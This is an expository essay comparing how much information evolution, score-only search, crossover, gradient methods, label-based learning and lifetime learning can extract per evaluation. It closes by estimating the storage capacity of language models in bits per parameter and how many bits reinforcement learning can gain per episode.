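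A simple method almost achieves this. The program starts from any string, flips each bit in turn, and keeps each flip that raises the score. This takes at most 1,001 evaluations. It also works if the bits have unequal weights or affect each other, as long as correcting a bit always raises the score.

The simplest program that imitates mutation and selection is much slower. It copies one parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/1,000, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. On average it needs about *e* × *n* × ln *n* evaluations to leading order, or 18,800. It uses most of them to correct the last few errors. When ten bits are wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about 0.37%, so the next improvement takes around 270 copies. The last wrong bit takes about 2,700. The program keeps mutating positions that are already correct, whereas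 flipping the bits in order tests each position once.

Flipping exactly one random bit per copy reduces the total to about 6,800. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* (Lehre and Witt, 2010) defined a broad class of programs that treat all positions alike. If each new candidate comes from a single earlier one, the best possible program in this class needs about 6,650 evaluations. Doerr points out that such a program can need on the order of *n* log *n* evaluations even if it has the answer built in, because it can choose how many bits to flip but not which ones. So these programs are slow mainly because random mutation uses information poorly, and only partly because they receive so little.

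Even a program that can store only one string and its score can solve the problem in a number of evaluations proportional to *n*/log *n*, because it can use part of its next guess to record earlier scores. But if a program with the same memory limit is given only comparisons between scores, the number must grow in proportion to *n*, according to *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015).

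### What crossover adds

A program that builds candidates from two parents can beat the mutation-only limit. Doerr describes one that stores two strings, which agree wherever it has settled the right value and differ everywhere else. At each step it picks one of the strings at random, flips one bit where they differ, and keeps the change if the score rises. Exactly one of the strings is wrong at every unsettled position, so half of the attempts succeed, and the search takes about 2,000 evaluations. The second string mainly marks the positions still to test, so the method isn't much like sex in nature. Doerr calls it very problem-specific, but reports that researchers have since designed a more natural genetic algorithm that also beats *n* log *n*.

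MacKay's recombining population would need about 80 generations for 1,000 bits. With 100 parents and 200 children per generation, a population large enough to lose few good bits by chance, it would use 16,000 evaluations. Recombination therefore saves many generations here but hardly any evaluations.

| Method | Evaluations for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|
| Lower limit if the program sees scores | 100 |
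| Guesses fixed in advance, then calculation | about 200 |
| Lower limit if it sees only comparisons | about 1,000 |
| Flipping each bit in turn | 1,001 |
| Two stored strings | about 2,000 |
| Best possible mutation of one parent | about 6,650 |
| Flipping one random bit | about 6,800 |
| Recombining population of 100 parents | about 16,000 |
| Flipping every bit with probability 1/1,000 | about 18,800 |

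Crossover is more useful when a search has to get past a range of low-scoring strings. Suppose the score drops to zero for any string with one or two wrong bits, and only the perfect string scores higher than those with three. Starting from a string with three wrong bits, mutation has to correct all three at once, which happens about once in 2.7 billion copies. But if two parents each have three wrong bits in different places, one child in 64 inherits the right value at all six. Doerr cites a proof that a standard genetic algorithm with crossover solves such problems faster than mutation alone, by a factor of order *n*/log *n*. The gain depends on the population staying varied, because crossing two identical parents produces nothing new.

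In other problems, crossover hinders the search. Andrews and Salzberg study genetic algorithms and hill-climbing, as Baum, Boneh and Garrett had in *Where Genetic Algorithms Excel* (1995). They divide the string into blocks and score each block by how its bits combine. In their two-bit case, a pair scores a point if its bits are equal, so 00 and 11 are good. If 00 and 11 are equally common in the population, their formula for complete shuffling gives exactly half good pairs in the next generation, however many good pairs selection has produced. This is because a zero from one parent is as likely to be paired with a one as with another zero. The population makes progress only after chance has made 00 or 11 more common at each place. A hill-climber can flip the first bit of each pair in turn and finish 1,000 bits in 501 evaluations.

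### Selecting from many candidates

Teytaud and Gelly also count what a program can learn by selecting from a population. If it keeps only the best of *λ* candidates, the choice provides at most log₂ *λ* bits. Worden's bound for a species with many offspring has the same logarithm, but a program can make *λ* as large as the computer allows. Even so, testing a thousand times as many candidates per round at best halves the number of rounds. The program needs at least 100 rounds to find the hidden string with 1,000 candidates per round, and at least 50 with a million.

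Programs can get more out of the same evaluations by using more of the result. For ten candidates in the hidden-string problem, the upper limits are:

| What the program uses | Bits from ten candidates | Bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Which one is best | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Which five are best | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| The full ranking | 21.8 | 2.2 |
| All ten scores | 99.7 | 10.0 |

Selection alone gives at most one bit per evaluation, because each candidate is either selected or rejected. A full ranking can give more, and the advantage grows with the number of candidates. If a program ranks each new candidate against all earlier ones, counting the possible rankings (ignoring ties) shows that it needs at least about 170 evaluations to find the hidden string. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) shows that a program can solve the problem using only ranks in a number of evaluations proportional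 to *n*/log *n*, as with scores. In a large random sample, the middle candidate very probably has half its bits right, and the program can use this to work out the scores of nearby candidates.

Most evolutionary programs don't use ranks this way. One reason to prefer ranks to scores is reliability, since rescaling the scores does not affect a program that uses only their order. *Comparison-based algorithms are robust and randomized algorithms are anytime* (2007) proves that comparison-based programs are the best by some criteria of robustness.

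A program needs a great many comparisons to set many numbers precisely. Locating a point in *d* dimensions to within a distance *ε*, in a region one unit across, takes about *d* log₂(1/*ε*) bits. Halving the remaining error therefore takes at least *d* comparisons, or a billion for a network with a billion parameters. Teytaud and Fournier later tightened limits of this kind in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*. The limits assume that the best point could be anywhere and that the program has to find that one point. If many settings of a network work equally well, the search needs far fewer bits.

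A full ranking could again help. Teytaud and Gelly constructed a problem in *d* dimensions in which ranking *d* + 1 candidates shows which of (*d* + 1)! equal regions contains the best point. In ten dimensions, ranking eleven candidates would shrink the search region by a factor of about 40 million, while selecting a subset of those eleven candidates has only 2,048 possible outcomes. But they designed the scoring function specifically to make this possible.

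### The same string with other scores

The number of evaluations needed depends at least as much on the scoring rule as on the program. If the hidden string scores one and every other string scores zero, no program can do better than trying strings without repeating any, which takes about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ evaluations on average. Counting outcomes gives a lower limit of only 999 for this case because it assumes that both scores are equally likely, when nearly every score is zero.

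At the other extreme, suppose the first bit is worth one point, the second two, the third four, and so on. Written in binary, the score shows which bits are right, so the program can submit the answer on its second try. A program that sees only ranks needs more than 999 evaluations for the same problem. No organism could use such scores, because selection would have to distinguish about 10³⁰¹ levels of fitness.

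An intermediate case resembles Worden's organ, whose stages have to come one after another. The score is the number of correct bits before the first error, so later bits have no effect until all the earlier ones are right. If the program knows the order of the bits, it can find the next wrong bit from each score, and the search takes about 500 evaluations because half of the bits are right by luck. If it doesn't know the order, the best possible program needs a number of evaluations proportional to *n* log log *n*, where *n* is the length of the string. A program that keeps only its best candidate needs a number proportional to *n*². Strict sequence, which Worden thought would keep evolution slow, is therefore much less of an obstacle to a program that can work out which bit to change next.

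### Bits per game

Reinforcement learning often involves games, where an evaluation takes at least one full game. In *Investigating Learning Rates for Evolution and Temporal Difference Learning*, Lucas calculated how much each method could learn per game and then tested both.

In his evolutionary method, *n* players meet in a league of *n*(*n* − 1) games and the winner becomes the only parent. Choosing the winner provides at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so each game provides at most log₂ *n*/[*n*(*n* − 1)] bits on average. This limit is 0.5 bits for two players, 0.037 for ten, and 0.006 for thirty. A knock-out tournament needs only 2(*n* − 1) games, which raises the limit for ten players to 0.18 bits, but the best player is less likely to win.

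Temporal-difference learning, the other method, estimates the value of each position and corrects the estimates during play. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999) describe a program that values two consecutive positions at 5 and 2. The drop suggests that the first estimate was too high, so the program lowers it. The game's result corrects the last estimate, and over many games the correction spreads to earlier positions. Lucas counted log₂ *b* bits for a move with *b* options, plus log₂ 3 for a win, draw or loss. For the board game Othello, this gives about 166 bits per game, hundreds or thousands of times the limit for evolution.

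To test the calculation, Lucas invented a game called Treasure Hunt. Half of the squares on a board hold treasure, in the same places every game. Two players take turns occupying squares until the board is full. The one with more treasure wins, and the players learn only the result. Each player has a number for every square and always takes the free square with the highest number. On a board of 64 squares, perfect play requires about 64 bits of information.

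| Method | Limit, bits per game | Games needed at that limit | Games actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, 2 players | 0.5 | 128 | 724 |
| Evolution, 5 players | 0.12 | 533 | 2,188 |
| Evolution, 10 players | 0.037 | 1,729 | 5,223 |
| Temporal-difference learning | 298 | 0.2 | 107 |

The limits rank the four methods correctly. (At one point Lucas gives 1,500 games for the best evolutionary method and 115 for temporal-difference learning, which would make the gap thirteenfold instead of sevenfold.) But the figure of 298 bits is far too high, as Lucas acknowledges, because it counts every legal move as information, although a move doesn't directly reveal where the treasure is. If only the final result counts, the limit is 1.6 bits per game, and temporal-difference learning needed 2.7 times as many games as that limit implies.

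Lucas also ran a version of temporal-difference learning that corrected its estimates only at the end of each game, and it needed 170 games. So the corrections during play helped, but most of the advantage over evolution remained without them. The learner used the result of every game to adjust its numbers for the squares on the final board, while the two-player league needed two games to make one choice between whole players.

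Evolution did worst against an opponent that moved at random. It failed to learn perfect play reliably on boards of more than 20 squares, because a moderately good player already beats a random one nearly every time. Once most candidates get the same score, selection can do little to favor the better ones.

Faster learning doesn't always lead to better play. Lucas describes earlier experiments on Othello in which temporal-difference learning was much faster, but an evolutionary method overtook it after millions of games. The player in those experiments had only 64 numbers to set. The best Othello networks he knew of were larger, and nearly all came from temporal-difference learning. In a pole-balancing comparison, an evolutionary method that also scored individual connections beat every rival with networks of about 40 connections.

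### Choosing what to test

*Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared natural selection with a learner that chooses its own experiments. The co-authors include Ogbunugafor and Mian, whose comparison of selection with a Bayesian learner was discussed in the first section.

The task is to find out which of two types, A or B, is twice as fit as the other. A population of 1,000, initially half A and half B, evolves by the Moran model, in which fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce but deaths are random. The researchers treat the share of type A as the population's confidence that A is better.

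The Bayesian learner instead tracks the probability that A is better. Before each step, it calculates which mix of the two types would be most informative, sets the population to that mix, and runs a single Moran step. It then updates the probability based on whether the number of A's rose, fell or stayed the same. As this probability approaches 1, the mix it chooses settles at 734 A's and 266 B's.

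Over 12,000 runs, the learner's average confidence levelled off after around 100 steps, while the share of type A in the Moran population took around 10,000. According to the paper's formula, with 734 A's, the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.12 per step in a typical run, so they reach roughly 60,000 to one after 100 steps. The Moran population can change by only one individual per step, so it would need 500 steps to replace all the B's even if A's won every step.

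However, at the same average level of confidence, the learner's probability varied much more from run to run than the population's share did. Miller-Dickson and colleagues suggest that slow change may protect a population from settling on the wrong type too early. This is speculation, since they tested only an unchanging environment.

The hundredfold difference also overstates how much better the learner is at identifying the fitter type. The researchers recorded how often each method favoured the wrong type during the first 150 steps, counting the population's majority as its choice. The learner that chose its mixes made the fewest errors. A Bayesian learner that only watched the population evolve did about as well as the majority, and one that tested random mixes did worse. The advantage in accuracy therefore came from choosing informative experiments, and Bayes' rule alone gave little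 or none. Unlike selection, the learner also knew the exact fitness ratio in both possible cases and could reset the whole population before every step.

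## What gradients and labels add in theory

The programs in the previous section learn only from a candidate's score. Most machine learning also uses gradients and labels (the correct answers to the training examples).

### The price of a gradient

A small model can show how a computer obtains a gradient. The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 2 and 1, it predicts 7. If the correct answer is 10, the squared error is 9. Raising the prediction slightly lowers the squared error by about six times as much, so the slope of the error with respect to the prediction is −6. The first weight multiplies an input of 3, so the slope for that weight is −6 × 3, or −18. The second multiplies an input of 1, so its slope is −6.

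The program works out the first −6 once and uses it for both weights. It would still do this only once for a billion weights, and each weight would add one multiplication, as it did when the model made its prediction. In a network with many layers, the program carries the slopes back from the last layer to the first, a method called backpropagation. Nesterov (2011) notes in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that this works for any function built from explicit differentiable steps, and that computing all the slopes takes at most four times as long as computing the function itself. A program that changed one weight at a time would need to evaluate the function a billion and one times for a billion weights.

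Backpropagation requires every step between the parameters and the score to be known, and it has to store the intermediate results. Natural selection has no equivalent, because an animal's number of offspring doesn't show how each base in its DNA contributed.

A program without gradients can instead make a small random change to all the parameters at once, measure how the score changes, and move forward or backward along that direction depending on the result. Suppose the error forms a perfectly round bowl in 1,000 dimensions. One gradient step, which takes about as much computation as four evaluations, can reach the bottom. A random direction is almost at right angles to the best one, and moving to the lowest point along it removes only a thousandth of the remaining error on average. Removing 99% of the error this way takes about 4,600 steps.

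Nesterov proved that for convex functions, which have a single valley, such methods usually need at most *n* times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where *n* is the number of parameters (journal version in Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017). In his test on a smooth function, the gradient method took 7,654 steps to reach the highest accuracy, and random search took about 4*n* times as many. He thinks the extra factor of four probably comes from his cautious step size.

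Results on a function with sharp corners were less regular. With eight variables, one version of random search needed about 1,000 steps, while the standard method needed 8,609, a result Nesterov had not expected. With 256 variables, that version of random search needed 168,000 steps and the standard method needed 202.

Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* that, for smooth convex functions, using scores more cleverly can't remove the penalty in general. If a good gradient method needs about *S* steps in the worst case, a method that uses only scores needs a number of evaluations proportional to *n* × *S*, as long as *S* is no larger than *n*. The constant in their proof is 1/4,096, so the result shows how the penalty grows but gives little information about its size.

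The bound holds even if every score is an exact real number, which could carry unlimited bits. The penalty therefore has a different source from the previous section's limits, which came from counting the possible scores. In a quadratic bowl, each score gives one equation, but the bowl's formula has about *n*²/2 unknown coefficients.

Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proved that for convex functions with corners, methods without randomness need at least on the order of *n*²/log *n* scores to reach an accuracy that takes about *n* gradients. This nearly closed a gap in the theory that dated from 1996. Kerger credits the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem and provides a computer-checkable version of the proof.

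### When few directions matter

The penalty of *n* applies when the score is about equally sensitive to changes in every direction. Large networks can be far less demanding. For a quadratic bowl, a short calculation gives the penalty as about

(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)/*h*ₘₐₓ + 2,

where *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the curvatures in the different directions and *h*ₘₐₓ is the largest. The fraction is the effective dimension. If a model has a billion parameters but the score curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in all the others, the penalty is 102. Slight curvature still adds up, though. If each of the other directions has a millionth of the largest curvature, the penalty rises to about 1,100.

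*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to explain why its score-only method performed about as well as backpropagation on several tasks, even though theory had predicted that such methods would be catastrophically slow on large language models. The method didn't have to store intermediate results, so it could train a model with 30 billion parameters on a single processor that could handle only 2.7 billion with backpropagation. In some cases it also used half the processor time.

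Malladi and colleagues were fine-tuning, or adjusting, a model that had already learned a great deal from gradient descent. They argue that this earlier training is part of the reason their method works. The result therefore doesn't show that a score-only method could have trained the model from the beginning with a similar amount of computation.

Evolution strategies had typically been applied to models with at most a few million parameters, according to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which tests them directly on models with billions. (A later section compares the results with those of gradient training.) *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that nearly all random changes to such a large model are almost at right angles to the useful direction, so repeated updates can move the model far from its starting point with little improvement. *Hyper-ES* instead searches a much lower-dimensional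 space built from directions known to reduce the error, which gives up part of the method's independence from gradients.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which every perturbed copy scores worse than its parent, yet the parent keeps improving. The authors attribute this to the interaction of noise and curvature. For example, suppose a parent scores 100, and two opposite changes to it produce scores of 96 and 94. On the parabola through these three scores, moving a tenth of the way towards the first copy gives 100.05. A genetic algorithm that replaced the parent only with a better copy would be stuck here, but an evolution strategy can use the difference between the two lower scores to choose a direction.

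### Labels and averages

A program that receives only scores needs at least 100 attempts on average to find the 1,000-bit hidden string from the previous section, but a program that received a label for each bit would have the whole string at once. Finding a rule that works on new questions is harder than memorising answers, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied this harder problem in *Evolvability* (2009).

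Valiant treats an organism as a rule that gives an action for every condition it might meet. There is also an ideal rule, which gives the best action each time. If the two possible actions are +1 and −1, the organism's performance is

Σ *D*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where *D*(*x*) is how often condition *x* occurs, *r*(*x*) is the organism's action and *f*(*x*) is the ideal one. This correlation is 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for behaviour no better than chance.

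Each generation tests a limited number of mutants under a limited number of conditions. If some mutants clearly outperform the current rule, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about equally well may replace it. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if some scheme of mutation reliably gets close to any rule in the class, and if the required numbers of mutants, tests and generations all grow moderately with the size of the problem (like *n*² or *n*³ rather than 2ⁿ).

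One of Valiant's positive examples resembles a simple genetic switch. An organism should make a protein only when certain chemicals are all present. Mutations change the organism's list of required chemicals by adding one, removing one, or swapping one for another. Valiant proved that selection can find the right list if every combination of chemicals is equally common.

Vitaly Feldman used an earlier version of the theory in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) to prove that a class of rules is evolvable exactly when a program can learn it from correlations alone. Such a program can test any rule and find out roughly how well it correlates with the ideal one, but it never sees the correct action for a particular condition. It is easy to prove that every evolvable class can be learned this way, because an organism's performance is itself a correlation. To prove the converse, Feldman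 designed genomes that record the results of earlier tests, and mutations that carry out the next test.

Real mutations are not designed this way, so a proof that a class is evolvable is only weak evidence that organisms could evolve it. The negative results are more informative because they hold for every possible mutation scheme.

Parity functions are the standard negative example. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the correct answer depends on whether an odd or even number of certain secret switches are on. Each labelled example gives an equation about which switches are secret. If only switches 2, 5 and 9 are on and the answer is "odd", then one or three of them are secret. About 102 random labelled examples are enough to solve for the whole set with school algebra.

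Correlations are almost useless for the same problem. A parity rule with one wrong switch agrees with the correct rule exactly half the time, the same as a rule with fifty wrong switches, so there is no slope to follow. Testing other kinds of rules hardly helps, because any single rule can be right more than 50.05% of the time for at most about a million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible secret sets. Even if each test ruled out a million sets, the search would take around 10²⁴ tests.

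The example shows that labels can help, but gradients don't necessarily. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that a gradient averaged over many examples is also nearly the same whichever parity is correct, so ordinary training fails too. The program that succeeds uses each label separately. If a small share of the labels are wrong, its equations contradict each other, and no one knows a fast method for that case.

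In *Evolution with Recombination* (2011), Varun Kanade showed that a population with sexual recombination can process many of Feldman's questions in parallel and combine the answers. For some classes, including lists of required chemicals under certain distributions, this takes exponentially fewer generations than earlier schemes but needs a larger population. Recombination doesn't make parity evolvable, since selection still acts only on performance. As in MacKay's model, the gain in generations is much larger than any gain in evaluations.

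These comparisons all concern particular kinds of problem, and a well-known theorem about the average over all problems doesn't make them pointless. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all score-only methods do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, provided they never test the same candidate twice. Nearly all of those assignments are random, so knowing that a genome works doesn't help predict whether the genomes most similar to it will work. Neither evolution nor engineering would succeed if real problems were like that. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which method is faster on problems with structure, including those that organisms and engineers face. It also ignores computing time and doesn't cover methods that receive gradients or labels as well as scores.

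### Selection as a learning rule

Selection can look much more sophisticated when described in the language of statistics. Under selection alone, the share of each type in a population changes by a simple rule:

new share = old share × fitness/average fitness.

Bayes's rule has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood/average likelihood.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. If two types are equally common and one has twice as many offspring as the other, their shares become two-thirds and one-third. The probabilities of two equally probable hypotheses change in the same way if the observation is twice as likely under one as under the other.

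Biologists usually write the rule for selection in continuous time, as the replicator equation. *Information Theory in Population Dynamics* (Baez, 2022) credits Marc Harper with showing that this equation is a continuous-time version of Bayes's rule. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) derives the same equation for simple models of imitation and of learning from rewards. In reward learning, behaviours with above-average rewards become more frequent, as fitter types do in a population.

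Selection also resembles an advanced form of gradient search. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, explain that selection moves a population along the natural gradient. This is the direction of steepest increase in average fitness when one measures distance by how distinguishable two populations are. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the average moves by

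(1/(*t*Σ) + *C*)⁻¹ × *g*,

where *t* is the total amount of selection, Σ is the variance of the trait, *g* is the slope of fitness at the average and *C* is its curvature. With a great deal of selection the first term vanishes, which leaves Newton's method, a fast technique that uses curvature to jump straight to a peak. Suppose the peak is 10 units away, with Σ and *C* both equal to 1. The formula gives a move of 5 units for *t* = 1 and 9 units for *t* = 9.

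The formula assumes an effectively unlimited supply of variants. In a population of 100, the best individual is typically about 2.5 units above the average, so selection cannot move the average further than that until new variants appear. Otwinowski and LaMont accordingly find that the normal approximation fails under strong selection, and that intermediate selection gives the most information about the landscape's shape.

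Their analysis of new variants also fits the earlier comparison with gradients. If a population is on a narrow ridge in many dimensions, a random mutation will probably fall off it. Recombination can do better because offspring vary mainly in the directions where their parents already differ. In nature this works fully only if genes don't interact, so Otwinowski and LaMont designed an artificial recombination that preserves the correlations between traits. Their algorithm performed about as well as established evolution strategies.

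Two processes that follow the same formula can run at different speeds, because the speed depends on the numbers in it. If a type has a 1% advantage, selection multiplies its odds by 1.01 each generation, so raising them from even to 100 to 1 takes 463 generations. A single experiment can have the same effect if one hypothesis makes the result 100 times as likely as the other does. In Baez's version of this point, the square of a population's rate of learning equals its variance in fitness. Species that can have only a few offspring cannot sustain a very large variance.

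Selection compares types that already exist, and the natural gradient on their population shares only summarizes how well each one did. Backpropagation, by contrast, gives the effect of small, untried changes to a model. A Bayesian can likewise assign some probability to a hypothesis that no organism represents.

*Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) derives related mathematics from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much can be learned from data about an unknown quantity. Frank leaves open whether the mathematical match between selection and Fisher information is a deep fact about selection or only an interesting analogy. The match is exact, but it is of little use for comparing speeds without the fitness differences and the number of variants.

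### Learning within a lifetime

Organisms can get closer to using a gradient if they inherit information about what their ancestors did. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) models asexual organisms that choose randomly among several types of behaviour, with inherited probabilities. Each lineage keeps a record of its ancestors' choices and shifts its probabilities towards them. Since lineages that chose well leave more descendants, the survivors' records are biased towards successful behaviour.

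Suppose one behaviour yields twice as many offspring as another, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Long records of survivors will show the more successful behaviour about two-thirds of the time. An organism that matches its own probabilities to this record raises the probability of that behaviour to two-thirds, and the next two updates raise it to four-fifths and eight-ninths. Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that the record is enough to estimate the gradient of fitness without communication between organisms. In their simulations, populations that learned from such records reached the best strategy faster than populations that relied on random mutation. The model requires organisms to pass on these records, for example through culture or chemical marks on DNA.

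Learning can also speed up evolution when organisms pass on only their genes. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) simulated this effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin had proposed in the 1890s. Their organisms had 20 genes, each controlling one connection in a simple network. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings was useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection could not favor organisms that were closer to the useful setting.

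Hinton and Nowlan then let some genes leave their connections open. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open. Each organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, stopped if it found the useful setting, and had more offspring the earlier it stopped. If all the other genes are right, their scoring rule gives these average fitnesses:

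| Open connections | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Each additional correct gene now makes the useful setting easier to find, so fitness rises gradually toward the all-or-nothing target. Guessing could not correct a wrong gene, and only about three of the 1,000 organisms started without one. Their descendants soon took over, and wrong genes almost disappeared within a few tens of generations. Many connections stayed open to learning, because an organism that can quickly learn the last few correct settings gains little from inheriting them.

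Learning in the simulation reduced the number of organisms needed, but not the number of guesses. A thousand organisms with 1,000 guesses each could make a million guesses in one generation, about as many as there are settings. A program that tried every setting in turn would have finished in about as many guesses. Learning helps in nature because an animal can try a behaviour in seconds but takes months or years to grow. The animal also has to recognise success when it happens, and the simulation assumes that it can.

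Krakauer argues that learning escapes the limit that mutation sets on the genome and lets a brain discard false hypotheses without anyone dying. But learning still has a limit, according to Krakauer: "what is learnt cannot exceed the complexity of the reward signal".

His limit on how much information a genome can hold is too strict for many species. He derives it from Eigen's error threshold, assuming one perfect sequence and equally unfit mutants. Genomes in the earlier models with recombination can hold far more. His point about learning doesn't depend on the exact figure, since no plausible genome could store everything a person learns.

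The limit on rewards is harder to assess, because Krakauer argues for it by analogy with selection and doesn't calculate it for any particular learner. Simple rewards can also add up. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, but a million games could carry 1.6 million. Not every learner depends on rewards, either. A brain that predicts what it will see next can compare each prediction with what it sees, much as a language model compares its prediction with the next word. The complexity of what it observes then limits how much it can learn, and an animal observes far more than it gets rewarded for.

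## Information measured in trained models and in brains

Researchers can measure learning more directly in a language model than in a species or a person, because they can write the training text themselves and know exactly how much information it contains. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train by predicting the next token.

### How much a model can store

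In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date (from 67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), subject (100) and employer (263) at random and put them into ordinary English sentences. Specifying these details and a random pronoun takes about 48 bits per person, and a model can't work out any of them from the others.

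Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well each model had learned the facts and calculated the minimum number of bits it would need to store to perform that well. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. At that ratio, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of roughly four million people. With 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter.

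The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to clean data. When seven of every eight tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying a random token takes log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, so a string takes 704. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one in four, two more bits are enough to specify it, and the model must have stored the other nine. Adding up the stored bits over the whole dataset gives the total that the model has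 memorised.

As the dataset grew, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits each. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best settings.

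Longer training may explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. The models in the second experiment processed about two billion strings, so each string in a set of 36,000 came up some 57,000 times. The number of bits per parameter also varies between kinds of model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and found about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the range that earlier work supports. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures capacity by how wide a transformer must be to memorise a given number of facts perfectly. Over the range it covers, the required width grows with the logarithm of the number of facts.

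On real text, the models in Morris and colleagues' experiments memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than they could memorise, they stored less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns. The 3.6 bits therefore measure a model's capacity, some of which may be taken up by trivia.

### From storage to a rate

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, includes a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. If training filled that capacity, the model gained an average of one bit for every 500 to 900 tokens.

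Language-model datasets usually have a loss of around one bit per token, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher John Schulman and his company, Thinking Machines. Adding up the loss over a first pass through the data gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. For 15 trillion tokens, that is about 15 trillion bits, at least 500 times what the model can store. Much of this loss comes from details that no one could predict, such as the name a stranger chose for a character. A general rule that takes a few thousand bits to store can improve predictions on billions of tokens, so a model can become much better at prediction without storing much.

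The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a much higher rate in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He assumed that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, this gave a capacity of 3 bits per token, which matched his estimate of the information each token provides late in training. But 30 bits is the space used to store a parameter, and the information measured in each parameter is only 2 to 3.6 bits. Using the measured values gives 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token, about a tenth of Ord's figure.

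Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the Llama model took around 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and gained 2 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per FLOP. Gain per second depends on how many processors the developer uses. If the run took thirty days, which is only an assumption, the model gained 6,000 to 11,000 bits per second.

These averages also depend on when training stops. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures and 2 bits after 1,000, so the shorter training gained five times as much information per exposure. Developers often keep training a small model long after it has learned most of what it can hold, because small models are cheaper to run.

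### What a pass or a fail can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. Schulman argues that policy gradient, the usual method, can learn only roughly one bit from each such episode, however large the model is.

His argument looks at how the program calculates an update. It first works out which changes to the parameters would make the model more likely to repeat what it just did. It then multiplies those changes by the advantage, which is the episode's reward minus the average reward for similar attempts. A good attempt becomes more likely and a bad one less likely. The first factor may contain billions of numbers, but the program can compute it without knowing whether the attempt was any good. Everything that the update reveals about the task comes through the advantage, so

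*I*(*G*; *R*) ≤ *H*(*A*) ≤ log₂ *B*,

where *I*(*G*; *R*) is the information that the update *G* gives about the unknown reward rule *R*, *H*(*A*) is the average information in the advantage *A*, and *B* is the number of different values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit. This is the same counting of outcomes that limits score-only search.

Thinking Machines calculated a limit of 320,000 bits for one of its own experiments, which used 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero over 5.3 million episodes. That allows at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is thousands of times less than the Llama model can store.

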